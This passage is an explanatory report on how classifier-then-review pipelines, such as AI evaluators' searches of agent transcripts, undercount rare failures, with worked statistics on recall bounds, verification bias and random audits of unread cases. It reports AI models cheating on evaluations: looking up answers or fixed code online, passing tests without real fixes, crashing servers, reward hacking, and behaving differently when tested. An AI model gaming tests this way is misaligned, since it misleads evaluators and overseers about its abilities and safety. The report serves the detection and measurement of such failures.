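# Estimating how many rare failures a classifier-then-review pipeline misses

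## What a classifier-then-review pipeline counts and what it leaves unknown

A classifier-then-review pipeline searches for rare items in a collection too large for people to read in full. An automatic classifier scores every case by how likely it is to be one of those items, and people then read only the highest-scoring cases. Evaluators of AI systems use this method to find rare failures, such as a model cheating on a test or deceiving a user. The resulting count of confirmed failures leaves out every failure among the unread cases, and these missed failures can easily outnumber the confirmed ones.

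The problem is older than AI evaluation. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) describes how lawyers looking for documents they must disclose in a lawsuit, and researchers gathering studies for a systematic review, let a search or a classifier choose what people will read. Medical screening sends mainly the people who test positive for further examination, and automated sky surveys pass only the most promising candidates to astronomers.

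### CAISI's search for cheating

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published the results of one such search, which looked for cheating in its old transcripts. CAISI tests models as agents, meaning that a model receives a task and some tools, such as a command line, and works in a loop until it submits an answer. A transcript is the full record of one run, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. In their overview of the project, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. For example, when OpenAI's o3 had to fix an old bug in an open-source library, it fetched a newer version of the library that already had the fix.

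CAISI built a tool to score transcripts because it had far too many to read by hand and, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, spot checks may not catch behaviour this infrequent. For each transcript, the tool assembles a prompt containing the transcript, background on the task (including the intended solution, where the benchmark supplies one) and a rubric. The rubric lists the kinds of cheating already known for that benchmark, with examples of what should and should not count, plus an "other" category for anything unforeseen. Three language models then review the transcript. Each returns the categories that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool combines the scores, and the detections in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) are those with an average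 confidence of 5 or more.

CAISI's last step was human review, which it used to validate each instance of successful cheating that it reported. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, GPT-5 found the answer online in three runs and o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, o3 looked up newer code in two runs, and o4-mini passed the tests without a proper fix in five runs.

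Hamin and Edelman convert the counts into percentages of the logs: 0.3% for Cybench, and 0.1% and 0.2% for the two kinds of cheating on SWE-bench Verified. The highest figure, 4.8%, comes from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. The heading above all these percentages rightly includes the words "Lower Bound", since two overlooked runs would double a figure based on only two detections, and CAISI warns that false negatives remain possible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the same warning about the output of its own automated monitor in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

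CAISI defined its cutoff, the score above which a case counts as a detection, as a level of confidence. In many pipelines, the cutoff depends instead on how much the reviewers have time to read. A team that can read 1,000 transcripts reads the 1,000 with the highest scores. A lower cutoff sends reviewers more false alarms but misses fewer failures. While developing its tool, CAISI deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss less, using "overzealous" model reviewers that might, for instance, flag any use of internet search. People could remove false alarms afterwards, but they could do nothing about a kind of cheating that the tool never flagged.

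Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, follows the same policy when it searches its driving logs for events such as collisions or needless braking. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes algorithms tuned to miss very few real events, with human reviewers removing the false alarms. For its statistics, the paper assumes that the algorithms miss none. This assumption is convenient because checking it would require searching an enormous amount of uneventful driving for a few missed events, but it sets the number of missed events to zero without measuring it.

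### The vocabulary and a running example

Different fields have different names for the parts of this pipeline. A *classifier* is any automatic method, from a keyword search to a language model, that gives each case a score. A language model used as a classifier, or in place of a human reviewer, is an *AI judge*. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by several evaluators, uses "scanner" for much the same thing. The cases that score above the cutoff form the *pool*, which people review. The cases below it form the *remainder*, which normal review never covers.

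Three proportions describe how the search went:

- *Precision* is the share of the pool that review confirms as failures.
- *Recall* is the share of all real failures that the pipeline finds.
- *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are real failures.

*Missed failures* are the real failures in the remainder, together with any in the pool that the reviewers failed to recognise.

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 transcripts. A classifier scores all of them, and reviewers have time to read only the 1,000 with the highest scores. They confirm 300 failures, a precision of 30%, and leave 99,000 transcripts unread. The numbers are hypothetical, but the precision is realistic. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of a type of software fault in AI compilers and runtimes, human reviewers confirmed 264 of the 780 records that passed an initial filter, or 34%.

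We also assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes, so every missed failure is in the remainder. We call the number of missed failures M. The whole log then fits in a two-by-two table with totals, similar to the one Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for the general case.

| | Pool (reviewed) | Remainder (unread) | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 300, observed | M, unknown | 300 + M, unknown |
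| Not a failure | 700, observed | 99,000 − M, unknown | 99,700 − M, unknown |
| Total | 1,000, observed | 99,000, observed | 100,000, observed |

Precision needs only the column for the pool, so the evaluator can calculate it at once. Recall and prevalence both need M:

recall = 300 / (300 + M)

prevalence = (300 + M) / 100,000

M is 99 if 0.1% of the remainder are failures and 990 if 1% are. Neither rate would surprise an evaluator who had just reviewed the pool, where 30% of the transcripts were failures.

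| Failure rate in the remainder | Missed failures | Recall | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 75% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 990 | 23% | 1.3% |

So the pipeline has found either three quarters of the failures or fewer than one quarter. In both cases, reviewers see the same 1,000 transcripts and confirm the same 300 failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from inside the pool cannot establish any useful limit on the number missed. Dubois and colleagues accordingly advise evaluators to sample some of the cases that a scanner did not flag.

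It may seem odd that recall could be as low as 23% when the classifier is plainly doing something right. Even in the bad case, a transcript in the pool is thirty times as likely to be a failure as a transcript in the remainder. The explanation is the size of the remainder. Let p be the precision and f the failure rate in the remainder. Since the remainder is 99 times as large as the pool, the formula for recall becomes

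recall = 1 / (1 + 99 × f / p)

If f is one thirtieth of p, then 99 × f / p is 3.3, so the pipeline misses 3.3 failures for every one it finds. If f is one three-hundredth of p, it misses 0.33 for every one it finds. For recall to reach 90%, the remainder can contain at most 33 failures, or one in every 3,000 transcripts. That is a demanding standard for any classifier, and reading a few dozen unflagged transcripts without finding a failure provides very little evidence that a classifier meets it.

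Some common summary figures, such as accuracy, barely differ between the two cases. Accuracy is the share of all transcripts that fall on the correct side of the cutoff. It is 99.2% if the pipeline missed 99 failures and 98.3% if it missed 990, because the tens of thousands of ordinary transcripts dominate the calculation. The Waymo paper makes the same point about safety events, where errors on very rare events barely affect an algorithm's aggregate performance, however much they matter to the decision to put a car on the road.

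Another is the number of missed failures as a share of the whole log. An evaluator with 990 missed failures could truthfully report that fewer than 1% of transcripts are missed failures, even though those transcripts are 77% of all the failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of cases are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all cases, the audit guarantees a recall of only 50%.

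### Failures found, failures in the log and failures to come

People often confuse the number of failures found, the number present in the log, and the rate at which the system would fail in future use. In the running example, the pipeline found 300 failures and the log contains 300 + M. The table does not include the future failure rate, and the evaluator could not learn it even from a perfect search of the log.

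CAISI uses the words "Lower Bound" so that the number of failures found is not mistaken for the number present. Content moderation on social media provides some information about the failures missed, because users can see and report posts that the platform left up. Each report that the platform confirms, using the same evidence and rules as before, identifies a failure that its first decision missed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that these confirmed reports set a minimum for the number missed, however few users report posts. That minimum may be far below the true number. A private log of evaluation transcripts usually has no such outside readers, so an evaluator must search the unflagged transcripts to establish even a minimum.

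Estimating a future rate from the log requires a statistical model and an assumption about conditions. The Waymo paper treats the number of events in a driving log as the outcome of a Poisson process, a random process with a fixed underlying rate per mile. By the same reasoning, if an evaluator knew that the log of 100,000 transcripts held exactly 399 failures, and if runs failed independently, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36% to 0.44%. This uncertainty is small compared with the threefold difference in prevalence between the two cases above. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar distinction between a platform's records, which may prove that it exceeded its error target in one batch of decisions, and a conclusion about its long-run error rate, which needs a separate model.

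The assumption about conditions is the weaker one, because a failure rate depends on both the system and its setting, and the setting can change. After its search, CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline, which blocks the lookups that o3 had used. The percentage from the old logs still describes those logs, but it would poorly predict the rate in the next round of the same benchmark.

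Evaluations usually differ from ordinary use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points to differences in context, task length and the help available to the model. Evaluators also choose many prompts because they are difficult or provocative, which can push the failure rate in the log well above the rate in deployment. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently during it, which can lower the rate in the log.

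OpenAI tested such forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used an AI judge to count the misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same judge to real traffic. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, which is respectable for events this rare. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

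Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Failures missed by the judge are not the obvious explanation, since the same judge produced both numbers. Finding every failure in the simulated replies would not, by itself, have eliminated the error.

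## Why the reviewed cases cannot show how many failures were missed

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that the verdicts on the 1,000 reviewed transcripts set no useful limit on the number of failures in the other 99,000. A tighter limit requires either an assumption about the unread transcripts or verdicts on some of them. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) derives the limits for any system in which AI agents decide which items a costly human assessor will see. These limits hold even with unlimited data, so a bigger log with the same kind of cutoff would not help.

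### The range of recall that fits the data

Only the transcripts in the pool have verdicts. The rest have only classifier scores, and a transcript with a low score can still be harmful. The evaluator would therefore have the same data whether the number of missed failures were 99, 990, or any other number from 0 to 99,000, so the data are not evidence for one number over another.

The range for recall follows in two steps. Let a be the pool's share of all cases and p its precision, so that confirmed failures make up a × p of the log. Let H be the share of the log that consists of missed failures. Then

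recall = ap / (ap + H)

H cannot be below 0, and it cannot exceed 1 − a, because the remainder is only that large. Recall falls as H rises, so the two extremes of H give the two extremes of recall:

ap / (ap + 1 − a) ≤ recall ≤ 1

In the running example, a is 0.01 and p is 0.3. The lower limit is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.99), so recall lies between 0.3% and 100%. Chang and Zhang prove that the interval is tight, meaning that every value inside it fits the data, so no analysis of the same verdicts can narrow it.

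More reading raises the lower limit on recall very slowly, and the limit can never exceed a, the share of the log that people have read. If reviewers had confirmed all 1,000 transcripts in the pool as failures, the evaluator could guarantee a recall of 1%. If they had read half the log and found 600 failures, the guarantee would be 1.2%. Chang and Zhang give a milder case, in which AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 submitted papers to human experts, who accept 120. The guaranteed recall is then still only 13%.

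The bottom of the range, where all 99,000 unread transcripts are failures, is implausible, but the reasons for dismissing it come from outside the verdicts, for example from experience with similar logs or trust in the classifier. These reasons may be good, but they would have to be precise. To choose between 99 and 990 missed failures, the evaluator must know the failure rate among the unread transcripts to within a fraction of a percentage point, and general trust in a classifier rarely supports an estimate that exact.

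Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study it for algorithms that help to decide on loans and bail. They derive a range of possible answers without restricting how cases come to have labels, and they need two conditions to get a single answer. Selection on observables means that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case is labelled is unrelated to its outcome. Strict overlap means that every kind of case has at least some fixed, positive chance of being labelled. An evaluator who does not want to assume anything about the classifier has to obtain verdicts on transcripts from outside the pool.

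### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients who screened positive. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this with a hypothetical imaging test for cancer in 500 patients. The last column of the table shows the corrected figures.

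| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

An analyst who uses only the biopsied patients finds that imaging detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall (called sensitivity in medicine) of 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each row to all the patients in that row. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal images had cancer, so about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal images probably did. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal images had cancer, so about 50 of all 400 patients with normal images probably did. Imaging therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%.

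The calculation assumes that only chance determined which patients with the same imaging result had a biopsy. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with a study's own data, because any other reason for the referral is by definition missing from the data. They add that precision needs no correction if referral depended only on the test result. This matches the running example, where precision was never in doubt.

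The corrected recall also depends heavily on the five cancers in the bottom row. With two, it would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because there were no false negatives among the verified patients. One false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%.

A hard cutoff is the extreme case of this weakness. If nobody with a normal image had a biopsy, the cancer rate in the bottom row would be zero out of zero, and the correction could not be calculated. Some medical tests have this problem. When doctors use a PET scan to look for the distant spread of oesophageal cancer, they can biopsy a bright spot, but a clear scan gives them no site to biopsy.

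Doctors have commonly recommended a biopsy for prostate cancer when a man's level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, exceeds 4.0 nanograms per millilitre. *Prevalence of Prostate Cancer among Men with a Prostate-Specific Antigen Level ≤4.0 ng per Milliliter* (Thompson et al., 2004) reported biopsies of 2,950 men who had never exceeded that level during seven years of a prevention trial. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15%. Even in the group with the lowest PSA levels, the rate was about 7%. Researchers could not have learned either rate from the records of men above the cutoff.

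### Selection by score and selection for hidden reasons

Machine-learning researchers call this difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. Anyone comparing an algorithm with the judge therefore lacks outcomes for the people the judge jailed, including some whom the algorithm would have released.

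Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, lets the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it is as strict as another judge, and compares the results. A pipeline with one fixed cutoff has no equivalent of a lenient judge, because nobody reads the transcripts below the cutoff.

Whether a correction can work depends on why some cases have labels and others do not. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain this for lenders, who see repayment only from the applicants they accept. If a lender decides purely from recorded features, accepted and rejected applicants with the same features should repay at the same rate, and a model trained on the accepted applicants can in principle be applied to the rejected ones. But if a loan officer rejects some applicants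 because of a court judgment that is not among the model's inputs, the rejected applicants are worse risks than their recorded features suggest, and the model will overestimate how likely they are to repay.

When cases are selected for review for reasons the data don't record, a model that predicts well on the reviewed cases can do worse than guessing on the rest. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to detect blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms (ECGs), using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among the examined patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among patients whom doctors had not tested.

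This happens because doctors usually order the invasive examination for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among examined patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only ECGs learns to treat it as a warning sign. The comparison is imperfect because the untested patients had no examination results, so the researchers had to use serious heart events within 30 days instead. That substitution is unlikely to fully explain the result, because models trained on forms of the disease that do show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709.

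The reviewers in the running example read the 1,000 transcripts with the highest scores and no others, so the example meets Liu and colleagues' condition about selection. An evaluation log would violate that condition if its pool also included transcripts that a colleague had happened to notice and pass on. The running example still fails their condition about overlap, because transcripts below the cutoff have no chance of review.

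The usual correction, inverse probability weighting, cannot account for cases that had no chance of being reviewed. It uses each labelled case to represent similar unlabelled ones, so if people review one in ten cases of some kind, each reviewed case counts ten times. When the chance of review is zero, there is no reviewed case to count, and the weight would be one divided by zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, stress that this happens even when the data record everything relevant. For instance, some defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for bail because of the charge against them, so court data cannot show how they would have behaved if released.

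De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by assuming that experts are right wherever they always make the same decision. This is often sensible for experienced professionals. In the running example, however, it would label all 99,000 unread transcripts as harmless because the classifier did not flag them, so the classifier's own decisions would be used to judge its accuracy. The Waymo paper made the same assumption about its event detectors.

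### Extending the precision curve below the cutoff

Precision usually falls as the score falls, and reviewers can measure this decline inside the pool. One could then plot the decline and extend the curve into the remainder. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) develops a careful version of this method for lawyers and medical researchers who must decide when to stop reading a ranked list of documents.

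People first read documents from the top of the ranked list. The method then estimates the chance that a document is relevant at each rank by averaging over a sliding window, and fits a declining curve to those estimates. The area under the curve beyond the last document read is the expected number of relevant documents still unread. A Poisson model gives the margin of error. The method gives no estimate until people have found enough relevant documents and the curve fits them well. In tests on medical and legal collections, it reached the desired recall without excessive reading in most cases.

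Those conditions suit the method because reviewers can keep reading more documents when it requires them. In Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's illustration, people have read nearly 4,000 of 12,807 documents before the curve is used to estimate the rest. In the running example, reviewers have judged only the top 1% of the log, so the curve has to be extended over the other 99%.

At that distance, the choice of curve determines the estimate. The table shows two curves fitted to the 300 confirmed failures, using shapes that Stevenson and Bin-Hezam tested. In the exponential curve, the failure rate falls by a constant proportion from each rank to the next. In the hyperbolic curve, it falls at a similar pace at first and then levels off.

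| Ranks | Failures, exponential curve | Failures, hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 86 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 70 | 68 |
| 401–600 | 58 | 55 |
| 601–800 | 47 | 47 |
| 801–1,000 | 39 | 40 |
| 1,001–100,000 (unread) | 175 | 1,215 |
| Recall | 63% | 20% |

Within the pool, the curves never differ by more than four failures in any band. Chance would typically move the count in the top band by about seven, so the verdicts cannot show which curve is right. Yet one curve implies seven times as many missed failures as the other. A margin of error based on a single family of curves does not solve this. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's more elaborate model allows for uncertainty about a curve's parameters, but someone still has to choose the curve's general form.

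Both curves also assume that the classifier ranks every kind of failure roughly the same way. Suppose that 1% of all transcripts contain a form of cheating that the classifier does not recognise, spread evenly over the ranks. About ten of them are in the pool, where they hardly affect the curve, and about 990 are in the remainder. A curve can therefore fit the pool well and still miss most of these failures. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar problem in partly simulated data from a child-abuse hotline. A model trained only on calls with known outcomes did badly on calls that staff would confidently have dismissed, and tests on the calls with known outcomes did not reveal this.

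### Adding up the classifier's probabilities

Some classifiers give each case a probability of failure. Such a classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual failure rates, so that, for example, 2% of the cases given a probability of 2% are failures. With a calibrated classifier, an evaluator could add up the probabilities of the 99,000 unread transcripts to get the expected number of missed failures. If the probabilities averaged 0.3%, the total would be 297. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam describe earlier work on document review that similarly converted ranking scores into probabilities of relevance and summed them.

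The sum is correct if the classifier is calibrated in the remainder, but checking calibration means comparing probabilities with verdicts, and all the verdicts are in the pool. Suppose the classifier gives unread transcripts an average probability of 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. The sum is then 99, while the true number of failures is 990. In the pool, the same error of 0.9 percentage points would be nine failures among 1,000 transcripts, which is less than normal chance variation. A classifier could therefore pass a strict calibration test in the pool and still be wrong by a factor of ten in the remainder. The evaluator would already need to know the failure rate in the remainder to know that the probabilities there are right on average.

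The problem would be worse if cases were chosen for review for reasons the data don't record. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues calculated ideal risk scores for tested patients directly from the known probabilities, so the scores had no estimation error. The scores could still mislead when applied to untested patients.

Perhaps the best version of this approach calibrates the classifier on an older log that people have read in full, so that the verdicts cover low scores as well as high ones. It still assumes that a given score corresponds to the same probability of failure in both logs. This is doubtful when the new log comes from a new model, which may cheat in ways the old one did not. Many pipelines are further from the ideal than this. For example, CAISI's reviewing models returned a confidence from 1 to 10, and turning those numbers into probabilities would require labelled transcripts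 at every level.

### Agreement among AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to read the whole remainder. An evaluator might have several judges read it and treat unanimous verdicts of "no failure" as proof that few failures were missed. This would work well if the judges erred independently. If each of three judges missed 10% of failures, only one failure in a thousand would then get past all three.

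Chang and Zhang prove a two-part theorem about judges who share a representation of the cases. They assume that the judges learn about each case only through this representation, and that anything else affecting their votes is noise unrelated to the truth. An example makes the two parts easier to follow.

Suppose a model installs a newer version of a software library in each of 1,000 transcripts. In some, as in o3's case, the new version already contains the bug fix the model was supposed to write. In the others, the update is routine. If no judge checks what the new version contains, no judge can tell the two kinds of transcript apart, and every judge clears all 1,000.

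If 100 of the transcripts contain cheating, the judges make 100 errors. Flagging every transcript would produce 900 errors, and flagging at random would be expected to produce between 100 and 900. No method of combining the votes can therefore be expected to make fewer than 100 errors, which is the theorem's error floor. Adding more judges with the same blind spot does not lower it.

The theorem also shows that the votes cannot reveal how often the judges are right. If 600 of the 1,000 transcripts were cheating, the judges would cast exactly the same votes as before. Their unanimous verdict could be right every time, wrong every time or anything in between, and no statistic calculated from the votes could distinguish these cases. Methods such as the Dawid–Skene model estimate judges' error rates from patterns of agreement alone by inferring a hidden category behind the votes. That category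 might be "looks like cheating" rather than "real failure", and the assumption that it is "real failure" cannot be tested using the votes.

How far this applies in practice depends on how much real judges share, and the measurements so far are discouraging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models come from three different companies and were each 91–93% accurate. They nevertheless made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

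effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

These three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had a lower correlation, 0.21, and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. These figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because people themselves often disagree about such sentences. Neither paper tested long transcripts of agents at work. Still, Kohli also found about two effective votes when the task was choosing between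 responses.

The theorem's error floor applies only while the judges' shared representation stays fixed, so adding a judge with information the others lack, such as one that can look up a library's release history, could reduce error further. Hossain and colleagues also found that large commercial models and small open-weight ones share few errors, so mixing them doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But measuring this required a trusted answer for every item, as did Kohli's results, and an evaluator has no trusted answers for the remainder. Comparing which judges found which confirmed failures can provide an upper limit on recall, but only with an assumption about how their finds are related.

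## Random samples from the unreviewed cases

An evaluator can audit the unread transcripts by reading a random sample of them. Lawyers call this an elusion test, after their term "elusion" for the share of relevant documents among those nobody reviewed. Because the sample is random, the classifier's blind spots don't affect which of the unread transcripts the evaluator reads, so the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all of them. The method requires no assumptions about the classifier, but we still assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

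### Scaling up from the sample

Suppose the remainder holds N transcripts, and the auditors read n of them and find k failures. Then

estimated missed failures = N × k / n

In the running example, N is 99,000, so each transcript in an audit of 600 represents 165 in the remainder. If two of the 600 are failures, the estimate is 330 missed failures. With the 300 confirmed in the pool, estimated recall is 300/630, or about 48%.

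A different draw of 600 could easily have contained no failures, or four, and the estimate would have been 0 or 660. An exact 95% interval for M, the true number missed, accounts for this variation. Its upper limit is the largest M for which an audit would find two or fewer failures at least 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the smallest M for which an audit would find two or more at least that often. For two failures in 600, the limits are about 40 and 1,190, so the interval for recall is 20% to 88%.

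Calculating these limits requires the probability of each audit result for a given M. The binomial formula treats every draw as independent, with a failure probability of M/N, and the interval it produces is called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Auditors do not read the same transcript twice, however, so the strictly correct formula is the hypergeometric one:

P(k failures) = C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

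Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The two formulas give different results when an audit covers a large part of the remainder. In the running example, the audit covers 0.6% of the remainder, so switching formulas moves the limits by only a few transcripts.

A common shortcut sets the range at the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as if the audit's result followed a bell curve. For two failures in 600, this gives a range from minus 127 to 787 missed failures. The negative end is impossible but harmless. The upper end is a more serious error because it is about 400 too low. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) found that for samples of 20, the shortcut's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 85% of the time on average.

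Webber also shows that the recall estimate is biased upwards when relevant cases are rare. In one example, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 more among 100,000 unread ones, so the true recall is 25%. With samples of 100 from each group, the estimates average 31%. Part of the reason is that about one in twenty samples of the unread documents contains no relevant ones, which makes the estimate 100%.

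All this assumes that people have read the whole pool. If the pool is too large, the evaluator can sample it too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example with a corpus of 100,000 sentences, of which a classifier flags 30,000. Auditors read 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, then read 300 unflagged ones and find none. With 95% confidence, the flagged group contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences and the unflagged group at most 853, so recall is at least 85%.

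### Audits that find nothing

If the failure rate in the remainder is f, the chance of finding no failures in n transcripts is (1 − f)^n. An evaluator who wants a 95% upper limit sets this equal to 5% and solves for f. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

f = 3 / n

If an audit of 600 transcripts finds no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, or 495 missed failures. The exact binomial bound is 493 and the hypergeometric bound is 491. The pipeline could therefore still have missed more failures than it found.

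Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which represents how plausible each failure rate seemed before the audit, and update it with the result. The prior for a rate is usually a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of failures and non-failures already seen. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a standard option when the prior should carry little information. After k failures in n transcripts, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 0.5, n − k + 0.5), with a mean of (k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

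For an audit of 600 cases that finds no failures, that mean corresponds to 82 missed failures. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally plausible, gives 164. The 95% upper limits are 316 and 492, respectively. The estimates differ by a factor of two because the only failure in the calculation is the half or whole failure that the prior adds. If the audit finds two failures, the estimates are 412 and 493, and if it finds 20, they differ by about 2%.

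The next table compares the exact interval with the Jeffreys interval for three possible results.

| Failures found in 600 | Estimated missed | Exact 95% interval | Jeffreys 95% interval | Recall (exact interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–610 | 0–410 | 33–100% |
| 2 | 330 | 40–1,190 | 70–1,050 | 20–88% |
| 6 | 990 | 360–2,140 | 410–2,030 | 12–45% |

The top row has an upper limit of 610 rather than 491 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Evaluators should state which convention they use, since the choice alone changes the bound by almost a quarter.

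Exact intervals are wider because they guarantee at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, so in practice their coverage exceeds 95% for most rates. Webber prefers a close relative of the Jeffreys method that adjusts for the finite size of the collection, and found it accurate in every condition tested. That method suits comparisons of search engines, where errors in either direction matter equally. The exact interval is safer for a claim that few dangerous failures went unnoticed, because it errs on the side of caution and doesn't depend on a prior that readers could dispute.

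### A low failure rate with poor recall

An audit that finds two failures gives an estimated failure rate in the remainder of 0.33%, or one transcript in 300. The remainder is so large that estimated recall is still only 48%.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, study which of a language model's answers people should check when they can check only a few. They prove an identity that connects the quantities involved:

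failure rate in the remainder = prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − review budget)

The review budget is the share of cases that people review. In the running example, prevalence is 0.63%, recall is 48% and the budget is 1%, which gives a failure rate of 0.33% among the unreviewed cases. For a fixed prevalence and budget, this rate and recall can each be calculated from the other, so reporting both adds no evidence.

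The identity also gives a better baseline for judging the classifier. If reviewers had picked their 1,000 transcripts at random, the failure rate in the remainder would have been about 0.63% (one in 160), the same as in the whole log. With the classifier, it was 0.33% (one in 300), so the classifier only about halved the rate.

Recall can also be high when the error rate among unreviewed cases looks alarming. The literature review *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) had a second reader check 122 of 591 excluded papers and estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were wrong. That is more than 13 times the rate in the running example, but the estimated recall of the screening was 98.6%. At a 4.5% error rate, the 469 unchecked papers would include about 21 that were wrongly excluded, compared with roughly 1,500 that the screening had kept.

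### The TensorBound audit

*TensorBound*, the study of software faults, reports an audit from start to finish. Language models screened 7,509 public bug reports and security records and excluded 6,729. People then confirmed 264 of the remaining 780.

After fixing their definitions and the models' decisions, the researchers drew an audit sample of 600 excluded records at random, in three batches of 200. Two people judged every record independently, without seeing the models' decisions or each other's labels. They agreed on 592 and settled the other eight by discussion. The table shows the results, and what each batch would have implied if it had been the whole audit.

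| Batch | Records | Failures found | Implied missed failures | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 3 | 101 | 72% |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 34 | 89% |
| All | 600 | 4 | 45 | 85% |

The exact hypergeometric interval for the number missed is 14 to 111, so recall lies between 70% and 95%. If the researchers had stopped after the first batch, they would have found no errors.

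The estimated recall is much higher here than in the running example, even though the audit found four failures in 600 sampled cases instead of two. The remainder is far smaller, so each failure found represents only 11 missed failures, compared with 165 in the running example.

To pass, the researchers also required the audit to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the exclusions were correct. It could have passed with as many as 21 failures in the 600 records. This was a weak test, because 21 failures would have scaled up to about 236 missed and a recall of 53%. The result was far better than the pass mark, but anyone copying the design should set the mark in terms of recall.

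The 85% figure describes only the initial filter. It assumes that the later decisions, which cut the 780 records to 264, were correct. People reviewed each proposed removal. Outsiders can rerun the arithmetic but cannot check the verdicts, because the public files omit the list of sampled records and the reviewers' individual decisions.

### Stopping a review with a guarantee

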